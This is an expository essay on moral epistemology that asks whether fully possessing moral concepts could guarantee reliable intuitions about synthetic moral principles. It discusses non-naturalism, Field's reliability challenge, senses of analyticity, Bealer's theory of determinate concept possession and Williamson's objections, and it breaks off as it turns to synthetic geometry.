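# Whether understanding moral concepts can guarantee reliable intuitions about synthetic moral truths

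## The question, and what "analytic" and "synthetic" mean in it

Moral epistemology studies how people know moral claims, or come to believe them with good reason. One of its oldest ideas is that anyone can know some moral truths by understanding them and thinking them over, much as they can know truths of arithmetic. A more recent idea is that such thinking deserves trust because fully having a concept includes being able to get truths involving it mostly right. This explanation looks most plausible for logic and definitions. It is much less clear that it covers morality, especially for philosophers who think that basic moral truths hold independently of us and do not follow from definitions.

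### Robust non-naturalism

Those philosophers are robust non-naturalists. They hold that there are moral facts, and that these facts are not natural and do not depend on anyone's attitudes. "Natural" here means, roughly, empirical. *Why naturalism?* (Copp 2003), which defends naturalism, takes it to be the claim that moral properties are empirical.

G. E. Moore gave non-naturalism its modern form in *Principia Ethica* (1903). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* quotes Thomas Baldwin's summary of British ethics up to about 1960, according to which people thought Moore had refuted naturalism but rejected his alternative on metaphysical and epistemological grounds, and so gave up on objective moral reality. Non-naturalism returned with books by Russ Shafer-Landau in 2003 and by David Enoch and Derek Parfit in 2011.

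Parfit belongs on that list with a qualification. *Non-Realist Cognitivism, Truth, and Objectivity* reproduces the series of questions Parfit used to classify views in the field: whether normative claims (claims about what is good, right or supported by reasons) aim to state truths, whether there are any such truths, whether they are irreducibly normative, and whether they have ontological implications. A "metaphysical" non-naturalist answers yes to all four, while Parfit answers no to the last. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) likens normative truths to mathematical ones, and adds that mathematicians need not fear that arithmetic is all false because there aren't any numbers. The epistemological problem is much the same whichever answer one gives to the last question, since moral facts have no causal effects on either view.

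A basic moral principle is a necessary truth of the form "whatever has descriptive feature D has moral feature M" that does not derive from a further moral principle. One example is the amusement principle, which says that it is wrong to inflict extreme pain on a person just for one's own amusement. Hardly anyone doubts it, so controversy cannot explain whatever is puzzling about how we know it. If someone derives it from a wider principle, such as that causing suffering without good reason is wrong, then the wider principle is the basic one, and the same puzzle arises about how we know that principle.

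### A priori justification and intuition

Non-naturalists typically say that we know such principles a priori. *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori* (Wright 2023) gives the standard conception of the a priori as knowledge or justified belief that one can reach just by lucid thinking, without relying on empirical evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* contrasts the claim that torturing children just for fun is wrong, which is a candidate for a priori justification, with the claim that torture often produces unreliable testimony, which requires empirical evidence.

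The definition needs loosening. A proposition can be a priori even if grasping it requires experience, as acquiring the concept of pain does. A priori justification is also fallible. Kant may well have had it for the claim that every event has a cause, which many physicists now reject. Empirical evidence can undercut it too, as when someone who has worked carefully through a proof learns that they are mad. Copp uses a stricter notion, "strongly a priori", for propositions that admit no empirical evidence against them. Copp takes the central dispute between naturalists and their opponents to be whether any synthetic claim that something has a moral property is strongly a priori, and thinks that none is. A non-naturalist who holds only that some of these claims are a priori in the ordinary, fallible sense has less to defend.

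An intuition is an intellectual seeming in which a proposition, when one considers it, seems true and necessarily so. One can have an intuition without the corresponding belief, or the belief without the intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* gives the example of a student who believes a theorem on a teacher's word and only later, after considering some examples, "sees" that it is true. Conversely, the claim that taking one bean away from a heap always leaves a heap still seems true to people who have stopped believing it after following it to the conclusion that zero beans make a heap.

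### The reliability challenge

A tomato's colour affects the light that reaches the eye, which causes the belief that the tomato is red. This causal chain explains why beliefs about tomatoes tend to be true. Robust non-naturalists usually hold that moral facts cause nothing. On this view, upbringing, culture and natural selection shaped our belief that hurting people for fun is wrong, but its wrongness did not. Why would beliefs with that history match the moral facts, other than by luck?

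Paul Benacerraf raised the best-known form of the problem in the philosophy of mathematics in 1973, and Hartry Field sharpened it in 1989. In Field's version, as Sinan Dogramaci gives it in *Apriority*, people who hold that nothing explains the reliability of their beliefs on a subject cannot rationally keep those beliefs. A demand for proof would be too strong, because nobody can prove even that perception is reliable without relying on perception. Field lets believers assume that their beliefs are mostly true while they look for an explanation, but he rejects the idea that beliefs match the facts over a large range of propositions with nothing to explain the match.

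If basic moral principles are necessary, the basic moral facts could not have been different, but this does not explain why we ended up with beliefs that fit them. Parfit argues in *Normativity* (2006) that if intense suffering is bad, there could not be a world in which suffering was otherwise the same but not bad. Even so, people with another upbringing or evolutionary past might have believed that amusement was an excellent reason for cruelty.

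Dogramaci argues that appealing to intuition does not help by itself, because it leads to a dilemma. If intuition is a special faculty in touch with non-causal facts, it is not credible. If it is a mere seeming, an internal state that anyone could have at any time, we so far have no reason to expect it to track anything.

Non-naturalists have been fairly open about the gap. Parfit concedes that people with his view cannot say much about how we understand normative concepts or recognise normative truths, though he later tried to say more. In *Knowing What Matters*, Chappell (2012) criticises his reply to sceptics who argue from the causal origins of normative beliefs, objecting that Parfit grants the sceptic's first step and then relies on a distinction too weak to block the rest of the argument. Chappell would concede less to the sceptic and insist that people with the right kind of psychology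 can have moral knowledge. Anyone persuaded by Field will still want to know how the right psychology is connected to the truth.

### Why concepts look like the answer

To have the concept expressed by "and", a person must be disposed to infer *p* from "*p* and *q*", to infer *q* from it, and to infer "*p* and *q*" from *p* and *q* together. Someone who systematically refused these inferences would not mean *and* by the word. Because the inferences preserve truth, anyone who has the concept is disposed to reason reliably with it, without needing causal contact with a logical fact.

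It might still be a coincidence that the inferences which go with a concept are good ones. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior mocked the idea that inferences can be good simply because they go with a concept. He invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules that let us infer "*p* tonk *q*" from *p*, and *q* from "*p* tonk *q*". Together they lead from any claim to any other. Nuel Belnap and many after him concluded instead that "tonk" has no meaning, because nothing it could stand for would make both rules preserve truth. Dogramaci sets out the positive theory that this suggests. When we come to understand a new word, we implicitly stipulate that it expresses whatever makes certain inferences truth-preserving. Such a thing exists for "and" but not for "tonk". On this theory, our reasoning matches the facts because of how the word got its meaning, not by luck. Paul Horwich objects that stipulating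 truths cannot explain how we understand meanings, and that facts about what constitutes meaning cannot make our inferences reliable.

A non-naturalist facing Field's challenge would want an explanation of this kind because it doesn't require moral facts to have causal power or people to have a special faculty for detecting them. If competence with "wrong" included a tendency to get principles like the amusement principle right, our moral beliefs would fit the moral facts for much the same reason that our inferences with "and" preserve truth.

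But "wrong" is not obviously like "and". Once the rules for using "and" are fixed, there seems to be nothing else that the concept has to match. Non-naturalists think wrongness is a feature that acts would have even if no one had a word for it, so the claim that learning the word enables a person to tell which acts are wrong needs some argument.

### Four notions that go by the name "analytic"

Philosophers often express this worry by saying that moral principles are "synthetic", meaning not analytic. But "analytic" has had several meanings, and the worry changes depending on which one is used.

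| Notion | What it takes | Non-moral example | Moral example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitionally analytic | Replacing terms with their definitions yields a logical truth | All vixens are female | All murder is wrong, if "murder" means wrongful killing |
| True by meaning alone | The sentence owes its truth wholly to its meaning, with no contribution from the facts | "All bachelors are unmarried", as some empiricists saw it | "All murder is wrong", seen the same way |
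| Epistemically analytic | Understanding the proposition is enough for justified belief in it | A quadrilateral has four interior angles | The amusement principle (disputed) |
| Conceptual truth | The proposition is true in virtue of the natures of its concepts | Whatever is crimson is red | The amusement principle (disputed) |

Under the definitional notion, a sentence is analytic if replacing its terms with their definitions turns it into a logical truth. "All vixens are female" becomes "all female foxes are female", an instance of "if A and B, then A". This is Gottlob Frege's conception. Kant's was narrower, since he required the concept of the subject to contain the concept of the predicate, as *bachelor* contains *unmarried*. W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that no clear line separates analytic sentences from sentences people merely accept very firmly. Many philosophers found that persuasive,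 though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral a priorism reports that a majority still accept the distinction.

Substituting synonyms can't show that the amusement principle is analytic, as it can for the claim about vixens. That would require a definition of "wrong" that mentioned pain or amusement, or a definition of "inflicting extreme pain for amusement" that mentioned wrongness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the a priori accordingly lists the wrongness of torturing children for fun as a synthetic a priori proposition, along with the claim that nothing can be red and green all over at once. The amusement principle describes the act in purely descriptive terms, which "murder" and "cruel" are not. "Cruel" is a thick term, one that both describes and evaluates, whereas a thin term such as "wrong" only evaluates. "Cruelty is wrong" might therefore be partly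 a matter of definition.

Truth by meaning alone is a stronger notion, and probably no sentence is true in this way. "All vixens are female" is true because it means that all vixens are female *and* because all vixens are, in fact, female. Every true sentence depends in the same way on things being as it says they are. Paul Boghossian, who has done much to revive talk of analyticity, agrees with Quine in rejecting this notion. The definitional notion survives the rejection because it requires only that a sentence reduce to a logical truth, whatever makes logical truths true. A robust non-naturalist has no use for truth by meaning alone anyway. On this view, how we use words determines which claim we make when we say that hurting people for fun is wrong, but it doesn't make the claim true.

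A proposition is epistemically analytic if understanding it can suffice for justifiably believing it, whatever makes it true. Some moral intuitionists think basic moral principles have this status. The leading example is Robert Audi's theory of self-evidence, which grounds our knowledge of basic moral truths in our understanding of them. Stratton-Lake discusses this theory in *Intuition, Self-evidence, and understanding*.

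Showing that a principle is epistemically analytic would still not answer Field, because a belief can be justified without being reliable, or the reverse. A brain in a vat that is fed misleading experiences seems to have justified beliefs about its surroundings, though nearly all of them are false. A clairvoyant who has no idea that the gift works seems unjustified despite being reliable. Dogramaci uses both cases to challenge philosophers who explain a priori justification by a guarantee of reliability. The cases also suggest that a theory could show that understanding the amusement principle justifies believing it, without explaining why that belief matches the moral facts.

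Finally, conceptual truth concerns what makes a proposition true, and some conceptual truths may not follow from definitions. Crimson is a shade of red, but it is hard to say what one would add to "red" to define "crimson" without mentioning crimson. The example is disputable, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts it as definitional. If concepts have natures that no definition captures, some conceptual truths are synthetic in the definitional sense. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, in *The Moral Fixed Points* (2014), hold that some substantive moral claims, much like the amusement principle, are conceptual truths. A conceptual truth need not be obvious. Someone who understands the concepts poorly could miss it, and even someone who understands them well might not see it easily.

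### In what sense Moore, Parfit and Shafer-Landau take moral principles to be synthetic

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore says that "good" cannot be defined and concludes that propositions about the good are "all of them synthetic and never analytic". Taken literally, this is too strong, since "whatever is good is good" is about the good and is analytic. He means claims about *which* things are good. He writes that nobody can foist on us the axiom that pleasure is the only good by pretending that this is what the word means. His best-known support for this is the open question argument, that we can still sensibly ask "it is pleasant, but is it good?"; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that the same test applies to "right" and "ought". If "good" has no definition, no definition can turn a claim about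 which things are good into a truth of logic. It does not follow that such claims are not conceptual truths, or that understanding cannot justify them.

Parfit reaches the same conclusion by considering meaning. In *Normativity* he allows that we can explain some normative concepts by others, as when we say that suffering is bad in the sense that we have reason to prevent it. But he holds that we cannot explain them in non-normative terms, and that normative statements neither mean the same as statements about natural facts nor report the same facts. He later drew a comparison with arithmetic. "The only even prime number" and "the positive square root of 4" necessarily pick out the same number, 2, but being the only even prime number is not what it is to be the positive square root of 4. Similarly, a descriptive concept might necessarily apply to all and only wrong acts without telling us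 what "wrong" means. On this view, basic moral principles are necessary, non-empirical and synthetic in the definitional sense.

Shafer-Landau is the hardest of the three to classify. *Moral Realism*, a review of his 2003 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, compares his position with non-reductive physicalism in the philosophy of mind. It also reports that he takes some principles to be self-evident, such as that, other things equal, it is wrong to take pleasure in another's pain. Because he does not reduce moral properties to descriptive ones, he cannot define "wrong" in descriptive terms, so his principles are synthetic in the same sense as Moore's and Parfit's. But he also co-wrote the paper that counts some moral claims as conceptual truths. These positions are consistent as long as "synthetic" means only "not true by definition".

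### Two ways for understanding to justify

In *Normative Principles are Synthetic A Priori* (2021), Boghossian distinguishes two versions of "justified by understanding", which he calls Constitutive and Basis.

On the Constitutive version, being disposed to assent to a proposition is part of understanding it. For example, someone who refuses to infer *p* from "*p* and *q*" does not understand "and." If the same holds for morals, someone who sincerely denies the amusement principle does not understand "wrong" or some other part of the principle.

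On the Basis version, a person can understand a claim without accepting it, but understanding it is enough to justify accepting it. Somebody can know what a quadrilateral is, a closed plane figure with four straight sides, and never have asked how many interior angles it has. When the question comes up, their understanding justifies the answer "four" without any need to measure. Likewise, a person might understand the amusement principle completely and not accept it, but their understanding would justify them in accepting it.

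The Constitutive version makes the stronger claim about what understanding involves, but Boghossian himself has given a reason to doubt that this makes justification easier to explain. Suppose there were a concept, *flurg*, which nobody could fully grasp without inferring directly from the axioms of arithmetic that some numbers are flurg, and directly from that to Fermat's Last Theorem. Unlike the rules for "tonk", these inferences never lead from truth to falsehood, since the theorem is true. Still, nobody would be justified in believing the theorem on that basis. The example shows that being unable to understand something without accepting it is different from being justified in accepting it. As Dogramaci observes, the defender of a constitutive account then has to explain why there is no such concept as *flurg*, without inventing a rule just to exclude it.

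### Where the question is trivial and where it is open

Boghossian's use of "synthetic" is tied to this pair of notions. He argues that we have justified a priori belief in moral principles that are not analytic, meaning that our understanding of the propositions cannot by itself explain the justification. This is a much stronger sense of "synthetic" than Moore's. For example, the claim that a quadrilateral has four interior angles is synthetic in Moore's sense but analytic, of the Basis kind, in Boghossian's. Replacing "quadrilateral" with its definition gives "a closed plane figure with four straight sides has four interior angles", which is not yet a truth of logic, because one still has to think about how the sides meet.

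Boghossian calls a truth synthetic if understanding cannot justify believing it. On this definition, anyone who rests justification on understanding, as Audi does, has to accept that understanding moral concepts could not account for our knowledge of synthetic moral truths, but that conclusion is trivial. The substantial question is whether the amusement principle is synthetic in this sense, which Boghossian tries to show by argument and Audi would deny.

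Even the trivial answer does not apply to every theory. On some accounts, intuitions provide the justification, and possession of the concepts only explains why those intuitions are reliable. Dogramaci therefore classes the view of George Bealer, the best-known defender of this kind of account, as a hybrid. People who fully possess the concepts could have reliable intuitions about a principle that understanding alone cannot justify.

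In the definitional sense, the amusement principle is synthetic because no definition of "wrong" yields it. That leaves open whether having the concept *wrong* in the right way entails that one's intuitions about such principles are mostly true in good conditions. A similar entailment seems to hold for the concept of a quadrilateral. But someone who has that concept can reason from the fact that quadrilaterals have four sides, and it is not obvious what someone who has the concept *wrong* can reason from.

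## How full possession of a concept is supposed to guarantee reliable intuition

George Bealer developed the fullest general theory on which having a concept makes one's intuitions about it trustworthy. In *A Theory of the A Priori* (1999), he argues that intuitions are evidence because they are necessarily tied to the truth, and that they are tied to it because of what it is to possess the concepts they involve. This last claim is his answer to Benacerraf's problem.

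### Why count intuitions as evidence

Philosophers use intuitions as evidence. Many once held that knowledge is justified true belief. Bealer's *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* (1998) gives a typical counterexample. A driver passes mile after mile of what look like sheep and believes there is a sheep in the field. The animals are white poodles, except for one real sheep hidden among them. The driver's belief is true and justified, but intuitively it isn't knowledge. Intuitions like this led philosophers to abandon the definition.

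Using something as evidence does not make it evidence, since people use astrological charts that way too. Bealer argues instead that refusing to count intuitions as evidence is self-defeating. His main target is the followers of Quine, who hold that only experience and observation are evidence, that a theory is justified if it belongs to the simplest overall explanation of that evidence, and that the simplest overall explanation is natural science with the logic and mathematics it needs. These three principles contain the words "justified", "simplest" and "evidence", which are not part of the basic vocabulary of science. Quineans cannot define them in scientific terms either, because they argue that science in its simplest form has no use for definitions. Their principles therefore lie outside science and are unjustified by their own standard. Counting intuitions as evidence too avoids this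 problem, because intuitions can then support a revised set of principles.

This version of the argument works against Quineans because they are so strict about definitions. An empiricist who let science define "evidence" would escape it, though Bealer has other arguments against such empiricists. Even if the argument succeeded completely, it would show only that we must treat intuitions as evidence and wouldn't explain why they are good evidence.

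### A necessary tie to the truth

Bealer uses reliability to explain why a source provides evidence, but only for basic sources. Testimony gives people reasons to believe things even if everyone around them is lying undetectably. Testimony counts as evidence because it is reliable according to the best theory they can build from more basic sources. Experience and intuition don't rest on any more basic source, so on Bealer's view they must actually be reliable.

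The reliability also cannot be due to natural law alone. Suppose cleverer beings used telepathy to plant guesses about hard theorems in a creature's mind, and the guesses were always right. The creature would still have no evidence for the theorems. Bealer concludes that a basic source of evidence must have a necessary tie to the truth, a view he calls modal reliabilism.

The tie to the truth can't be infallible, because some intuitions are false. One example is the intuition that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. This principle fails for the condition of not being a member of oneself, since the corresponding set would be a member of itself if and only if it was not. Bealer reports that the principle still seems true to him, although he no longer believes it. He therefore looks for the weakest tie that admits experience and intuition as basic sources and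 excludes everything else. He proposes that a source is basic if and only if, for cognitive conditions (such as intelligence, attention and memory) of some suitably high quality, anyone in those conditions who worked the source's deliverances into a theory would necessarily end up with a theory that correctly assessed most of those deliverances as true or false.

"Most" leaves room for paradoxes that nobody can resolve and for the occasional intuition spoiled by incomplete understanding. The tie is also holistic, since it concerns the theory one builds and not each intuition separately. *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* says explicitly that the theory's assessments must be mostly true but that the intuitions need not be. Taken literally, this would admit a source that was usually wrong, so long as good theorists could use what it delivered to work out where it was wrong. Bealer presumably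 doesn't think intuition is like this, but modal reliabilism as he words it is weaker than the claim that intuitions are mostly true.

Human beings may never reach these conditions. Bealer (1996), in *On the Possibility of Philosophical Knowledge*, thinks we approximate them only by cooperating, perhaps over generations, and leaves it open whether we will ever come close enough. He is more confident about elementary propositions, for which he thinks our present conditions are nearly good enough.

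### Having a concept and having it fully

Bealer explains this tie by distinguishing two ways of having a concept. People possess a concept nominally if they have beliefs, desires or similar attitudes whose content includes it. They can do this without fully understanding the concept. Tyler Burge described a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. The patient misunderstands what arthritis is, since it affects only joints, but his belief is still about arthritis, which is why a doctor can correct it. Another of Burge's characters has the concept of a contract but doesn't know whether contracts have to be in writing. We also credit animals and small children with beliefs that involve our concepts, perhaps only because of how we habitually describe them.

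Someone possesses a concept determinately if they possess it without misunderstanding, without gaps in understanding, and not just because of how others describe them. Bealer takes this to be what people ordinarily mean by understanding a concept. Reliability doesn't follow from nominal possession, since the patient may well have the intuition that arthritis could spread to a thigh. But so far, the definition of determinate possession only lists what it excludes. If "without misunderstanding" just meant "without getting things wrong", the guarantee would be trivial, so Bealer needs a positive account, which he approaches through an invented word.

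### The multigon

A woman starts to use the word "multigon" in her journal without ever defining it. She applies it to pentagons, octagons and thousand-sided figures. By chance, she has never considered whether triangles and rectangles are multigons. Suppose that the word expresses a definite concept, that she possesses it determinately, and that being a multigon is either being a closed straight-sided plane figure or being such a figure with at least five sides. (Bealer found both definitions under "polygon" in his dictionary.)

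One day, while alert and undistracted, she asks herself whether a triangle could be a multigon. According to Bealer, she will have the intuition that it could if her concept allows any number of sides, and that it couldn't if her concept requires at least five. If she has the wrong intuition, or none, then on his view either her cognitive conditions were not normal or she never had a determinate concept.

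This is plausible, but there are two ways to explain it. Her understanding might enable her to tell which property the word stands for. Or her readiness to call triangles multigons might be part of what makes the word stand for the wider property, so that her intuition fits the property because it helped to select it. *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, asks whether introducing the word through use helps Bealer's case or only obscures the issue. In *The Origins of Modal Error*, Bealer (2004) distinguishes his view from theories on which the right judgements help to determine what a concept applies to. He says that such theories already rely on the notion of fully understanding a concept. Even if that is right, it does not show that the multigon case favours his explanation over the other.

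The woman applies a second invented word, "chromic", to shades of red, blue and purple, withholds it from black and white, and has never seen grey. She can't have an intuition about whether grey is chromic, because she can't yet think of grey. Even so, she might possess the concept determinately and have the right intuition on first seeing the colour. Bealer adds that this would remain so even if the laws of nature prevented her from ever seeing grey, because any attempt to give her the experience put her in a coma. Determinate possession depends less on her present intuitions than on whether it is metaphysically possible for her, or someone who starts in qualitatively the same epistemic situation, to have the right ones. The laws of nature do not limit what is metaphysically possible.

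### A priori stability

The multigon case suggests a general definition. A person possesses the concept of being *F* determinately if and only if, for any claim that being *F* is or is not the same property as being *A*, the person would have intuitions that imply the claim if it is true, and would not if it is false.

The weak point is the word "would". Bealer (1998) explains in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession* that people's intuitions depend on which questions they ask themselves, how intelligent and attentive they are, and which psychological laws happen to hold. Someone might have the intuition that there could be a barber who shaves all and only the people who do not shave themselves. A more intelligent version of the same person would see at once that this is impossible, since such a barber would shave himself if and only if he didn't. It is unclear which of these intuitions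 the person "would" have.

Bealer avoids the question by looking at where the process of reflection ends up. A person gathers intuitions about cases and principles, looks for the best theory of them, tests its consequences against new intuitions, and starts again, picking up new concepts along the way. Let *l* be a level of cognitive conditions, *c* a stock of concepts and *m* a way of understanding. A person *x* settles with a priori stability that *p* is true if, for some *l* and *c*:

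- at level *l* and with stock *c*, *x* goes through this process and reaches a theory that affirms *p*, while understanding *p* in way *m* throughout; and
- necessarily, at any level at least as high as *l*, and with any stock that includes *c*, the same process again leads to a theory that affirms *p*, so long as *x* still understands *p* in way *m*.

The verdict may change any number of times before *x* reaches *l* and *c*, but not afterwards. Someone who believes the barber is possible has not settled on a verdict in this sense, because they would reverse it if they were more intelligent. The device also lets Bealer refer to whatever answers such a process would yield without first finding them.

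Bealer defines determinate understanding using stability instead of "would". It is the way of understanding for which, necessarily, a property identity that someone understands in that way is true if and only if the person could settle with a priori stability that it is true. The "if" half is correctness, which means that any such identity the person could stably settle as true is true. The "only if" half is completeness, which means that the person could stably settle every true identity of this kind.

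### Water, beeches and the final analysis

This definition of completeness is too strong. Being water is the same property as being H₂O, but chemists had to discover this, and no one could have established it by reflection alone, however much their reflection improved. The definition would therefore imply that nobody determinately understands this identity, or any other necessary truth about a natural kind that only experience can reveal.

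Bealer therefore requires something weaker. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth is a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is a different compound, XYZ. People who understand the concept of water should have the intuition that, if all the water here is H₂O, the liquid there is not water. They should also be able to work out a priori that a population in our epistemic situation could have a true counterpart of our claim, one about its own liquid and chemistry. Bealer now requires only this last ability.

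This still tests whether someone understands a concept. Suppose that every drink on Earth contained certain hydrocarbons. A thirst-quenching liquid on Twin Earth that lacked them would still be a drink, but a liquid that isn't H₂O would not be water. Someone who didn't see this difference would not understand what sort of thing water is. Bealer calls this part of a concept its categorial content.

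For some concepts, the weakening changes nothing. Bealer calls a concept semantically stable if its counterpart is the same concept in any population whose epistemic situation is qualitatively the same, so the population's surroundings don't affect which concept it is. A true identity built from such concepts has only itself as a counterpart, so the original requirement still applies. His examples include "and", "set", "addition" and "good", though he gives no separate argument for "good". If "good" is semantically stable, anyone who determinately understands a true property identity about goodness could in principle settle it a priori.

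In other cases, the weakened requirement counts too many people as fully understanding a concept. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell a beech from an elm. He might have every possible a priori intuition about kinds of tree and still not fully understand either concept, because he lacks ordinary information. No fixed list of facts would fill the gap, so Bealer turns to what happens as people learn. Someone who half understands the concept of a beech and keeps acquiring true beliefs about beeches will at some point stop half understanding it, whereas someone who fully understands it can keep learning without any such change.

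The final analysis identifies determinate understanding as the way of understanding, *m*, that has these three properties:

- Correctness: necessarily, for every person *x* and every proposition *p* that *x* understands in way *m*, if *x* could settle with a priori stability that *p* is true, then *p* is true.
- Categorial completeness: necessarily, for every *x* and every true property identity *p*, or true denial of one, that *x* understands in way *m*, *x* could settle with a priori stability that *p* has a true counterpart of the Twin Earth kind.
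- Noncategorial completeness: necessarily, for every *x* and every true proposition *p* that *x* understands in way *m* and could believe, *x* could believe *p* while still understanding it in way *m*.

Throughout, "*x* could" is short for "*x*, or someone in qualitatively the same epistemic situation, could". A person possesses a concept determinately by determinately understanding some proposition that contains it.

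The correctness clause applies to all propositions, but the categorial completeness clause applies only to property identities and their denials. Even that scope may be too broad. On some theories of properties, if God exists, being a tomato is the same property as being a tomato such that God exists, and anyone who understood this identity would have to be able to settle the existence of God a priori. Bealer wants to exclude such contrived cases. The amusement principle falls outside categorial completeness because it connects two properties without identifying them. Bealer needs a further argument to cover truths of this sort, and it starts from synthetic truths in geometry.

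### Is the explanation circular?

If the woman is confused about triangles, her wrong answer about them is no evidence about her grasp of "multigon". So the test works only if she determinately understands the other concepts in the question, and a definition of determinate understanding that required this would be circular. Bealer compares the definitions of belief and desire in the philosophy of mind. Defining either seems to require the other, but one can define both at once as the pair of states that interact in a certain characteristic way. Similarly, he defines determinate understanding as the one natural way of understanding propositions that has the three properties. This description doesn't use the term "determinate", so it avoids this circularity.

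Boghossian raised a different worry in 2000. If understanding a concept requires having reliable intuitions, then citing our understanding to explain why our intuitions are reliable looks like citing opium's "dormitive virtue" to explain why it puts people to sleep. Bealer replies that he is explaining a necessary fact, and that one properly explains a necessity by stating what something essentially is. For example, we can explain why a square must have four sides by saying what a square is.

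The reply seems right, but Field asked about the contingent fact that people's actual beliefs match the truth. Bealer's analysis explains that fact only if people actually possess the relevant concepts determinately, and the analysis makes this at least as hard to establish as the reliability it was supposed to explain. In the Harvard handout's moral version, our intuitions about permissibility are evidence if and only if they are reliable, and they are reliable if and only if we fully understand permissibility. This doesn't much help someone decide whether to trust those intuitions. The handout adds that Bealer's case for the analysis rests on his own present intuitions about examples, so he must already possess the relevant philosophical concepts determinately.

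Bealer could point to how widely people agree about simple concrete cases, which he regards as one of the most impressive facts about human cognition. But people might also agree because they share a culture or an evolutionary history, which is the worry Field's challenge raises.

The handout also questions whether determinate possession gives modal reliabilism the tie it needs. Correctness covers propositions that a thinker could settle for good, but it doesn't establish how many of our intuitions would survive to be among them.

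### Thinkers who draw a blank

Kim objected that to possess a concept *C*, a person would need intuitions about whether *C* is identical with *A* for every concept *A*. Bealer (1998) replies in *Concept Possession* that this gets the scope of the requirement wrong. It requires only that if someone already determinately understands the whole proposition that *C* is *A*, that person, or a suitable counterpart, could settle whether it is true, or at least whether it has a true counterpart. Someone who has never come across *A* doesn't need to have intuitions about it.

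Another commentator, David Sosa, appealed to Mary, Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist who knows all the science of colour but has never seen red. Sosa suggested that her understanding of what it is like to see red might have all three properties and still be incomplete. Bealer replies that her understanding lacks categorial completeness because, unless it changes, she could never stably settle whether seeing red is like *this*, where "this" picks out the experience itself.

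Kim, Sosa and a third commentator, Orlando, also suggested that people might fully understand a question yet have no intuitions about it. Bealer answers that we may imagine their intelligence raised as high as is metaphysically possible, and that the range of their intuitions would grow with it. If they still had no intuitions about the question, he says, we should conclude that they did not fully possess the concepts. He asks what else could explain their lack of intuitions. One possible answer is that some truths cannot be known through any a priori reflection, even though the concepts in them are perfectly clear.

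The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Bealer accepts that, on his view, if no possible thinker could reach a stable answer to whether this is true, then nobody completely understands what a set is. His position is consistent, but it means that persistent failure of intuition could never count against the guarantee, since it would always show that someone did not fully understand a concept. We therefore cannot use the guarantee to support a particular person's intuitions until we have some other way to tell that the person fully understands the concept.

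### From possible thinkers to actual ones

Bealer uses the theory to defend what he calls the autonomy of philosophy, the thesis that philosophers could in principle answer most of their central answerable questions without relying substantively on science. Sarch (2010), in *Bealer and the autonomy of philosophy*, argues that the defence fails because the account of determinate possession faces serious problems and, even if it were true, would not imply that critical reflection on our intuitions could answer the central questions.

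The analysis shows why the second criticism has force. Bealer needs it to be possible to possess concepts such as goodness and knowledge determinately, and he supports this by saying that denying it would be ad hoc. This support is weak, since the paradoxes have made people wonder whether even the concepts of truth and set are defective. He can fairly reply that autonomy is only a claim about what is possible, and that we approach autonomous knowledge as we approach ideal conditions. But a priori stability doesn't limit how often or how badly theories go wrong before they stabilize, so thinkers might move steadily further from the truth for a long time even as they get steadily cleverer.

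### Experts who reject a logical truth

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson attacks the idea that understanding a claim brings with it any tendency to accept it. He imagines two native English speakers who reject "every vixen is a vixen". Peter thinks that "every F is a G" implies that there are some Fs, and a conspiracy theory has convinced him that foxes do not exist. Stephen thinks that vague words have borderline cases, in which sentences are neither true nor false. He believes that some ancestor of today's foxes was a borderline vixen, so he won't call the sentence true. Williamson thinks both are mistaken. But they use "every" as other people do in nearly all their conversations, and their views resemble ones that serious logicians have defended, so it would be odd to tell them that they don't know what the word means.

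This directly challenges the Constitutive version of justification by understanding, on which being disposed to assent is part of understanding. It also threatens theories, such as Carl Ginet's, on which having a concept involves having certain beliefs. In *Comments on Carl Ginet's "Self-Evidence"*, Comesaña (2009) raises a general concern about tying understanding to belief and questions Ginet's reliance on a very strict notion of full understanding.

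Bealer is in a better position because his theory concerns intuitions rather than beliefs. Peter and Stephen might reject the sentence even though it still seems true to them, just as the faulty principle about sets still seems true to Bealer. Williamson replies that he finds no intellectual seeming in himself beyond a conscious inclination to believe. Bealer argues that the two are different, because tampering with someone's brain could produce a spontaneous inclination to believe that gold has atomic number 79 without producing an a priori intuition that it does.

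After years of defending their theories, however, Peter and Stephen might find that the sentence no longer even seems true. *The Origins of Modal Error* suggests a reply. Bealer says that people can misunderstand a concept locally and temporarily, much as a generally healthy person can have a cold. Their other intuitions, he says, are sound enough for them to recover by reflection. Peter and Stephen could have had such a lapse, in which case some improvement in their thinking would lead them to stop rejecting the sentence.

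These replies preserve Bealer's necessary tie but make it harder to apply to anyone. "Every vixen is a vixen" is about as elementary as propositions get, so it belongs to the class for which Bealer thinks our conditions are nearly good enough. If Peter and Stephen determinately possess the concept expressed by "every", then intelligent, attentive people who possess it determinately can be wrong for years about one of the simplest truths involving it. If they do not, then a lifetime of competent use is not enough to show that a person possesses a concept determinately.

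## Whether that guarantee extends from synthetic geometry to moral principles

The completeness clause in Bealer's analysis covers only property identities and their denials, so it leaves out the amusement principle and the axioms of geometry. But at the end of his 1999 paper, Bealer argues that people who determinately possess the right concepts could come to know synthetic truths too.

### From triangles to axioms

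He says that if the answers to the central questions of logic, mathematics and philosophy were all analytic, correctness and completeness would already ensure that a possible thinker could find them. But he accepts that some answers are synthetic in the traditional sense, which is close to the definitional one. To cover these, he points out that some true property identities don't follow from definitions. For example, he holds that being an equilateral triangle is the same property as being an equiangular triangle. He also identifies being a plane figure whose points are all equidistant from a common point with being a plane figure whose arcs all have the same curvature.

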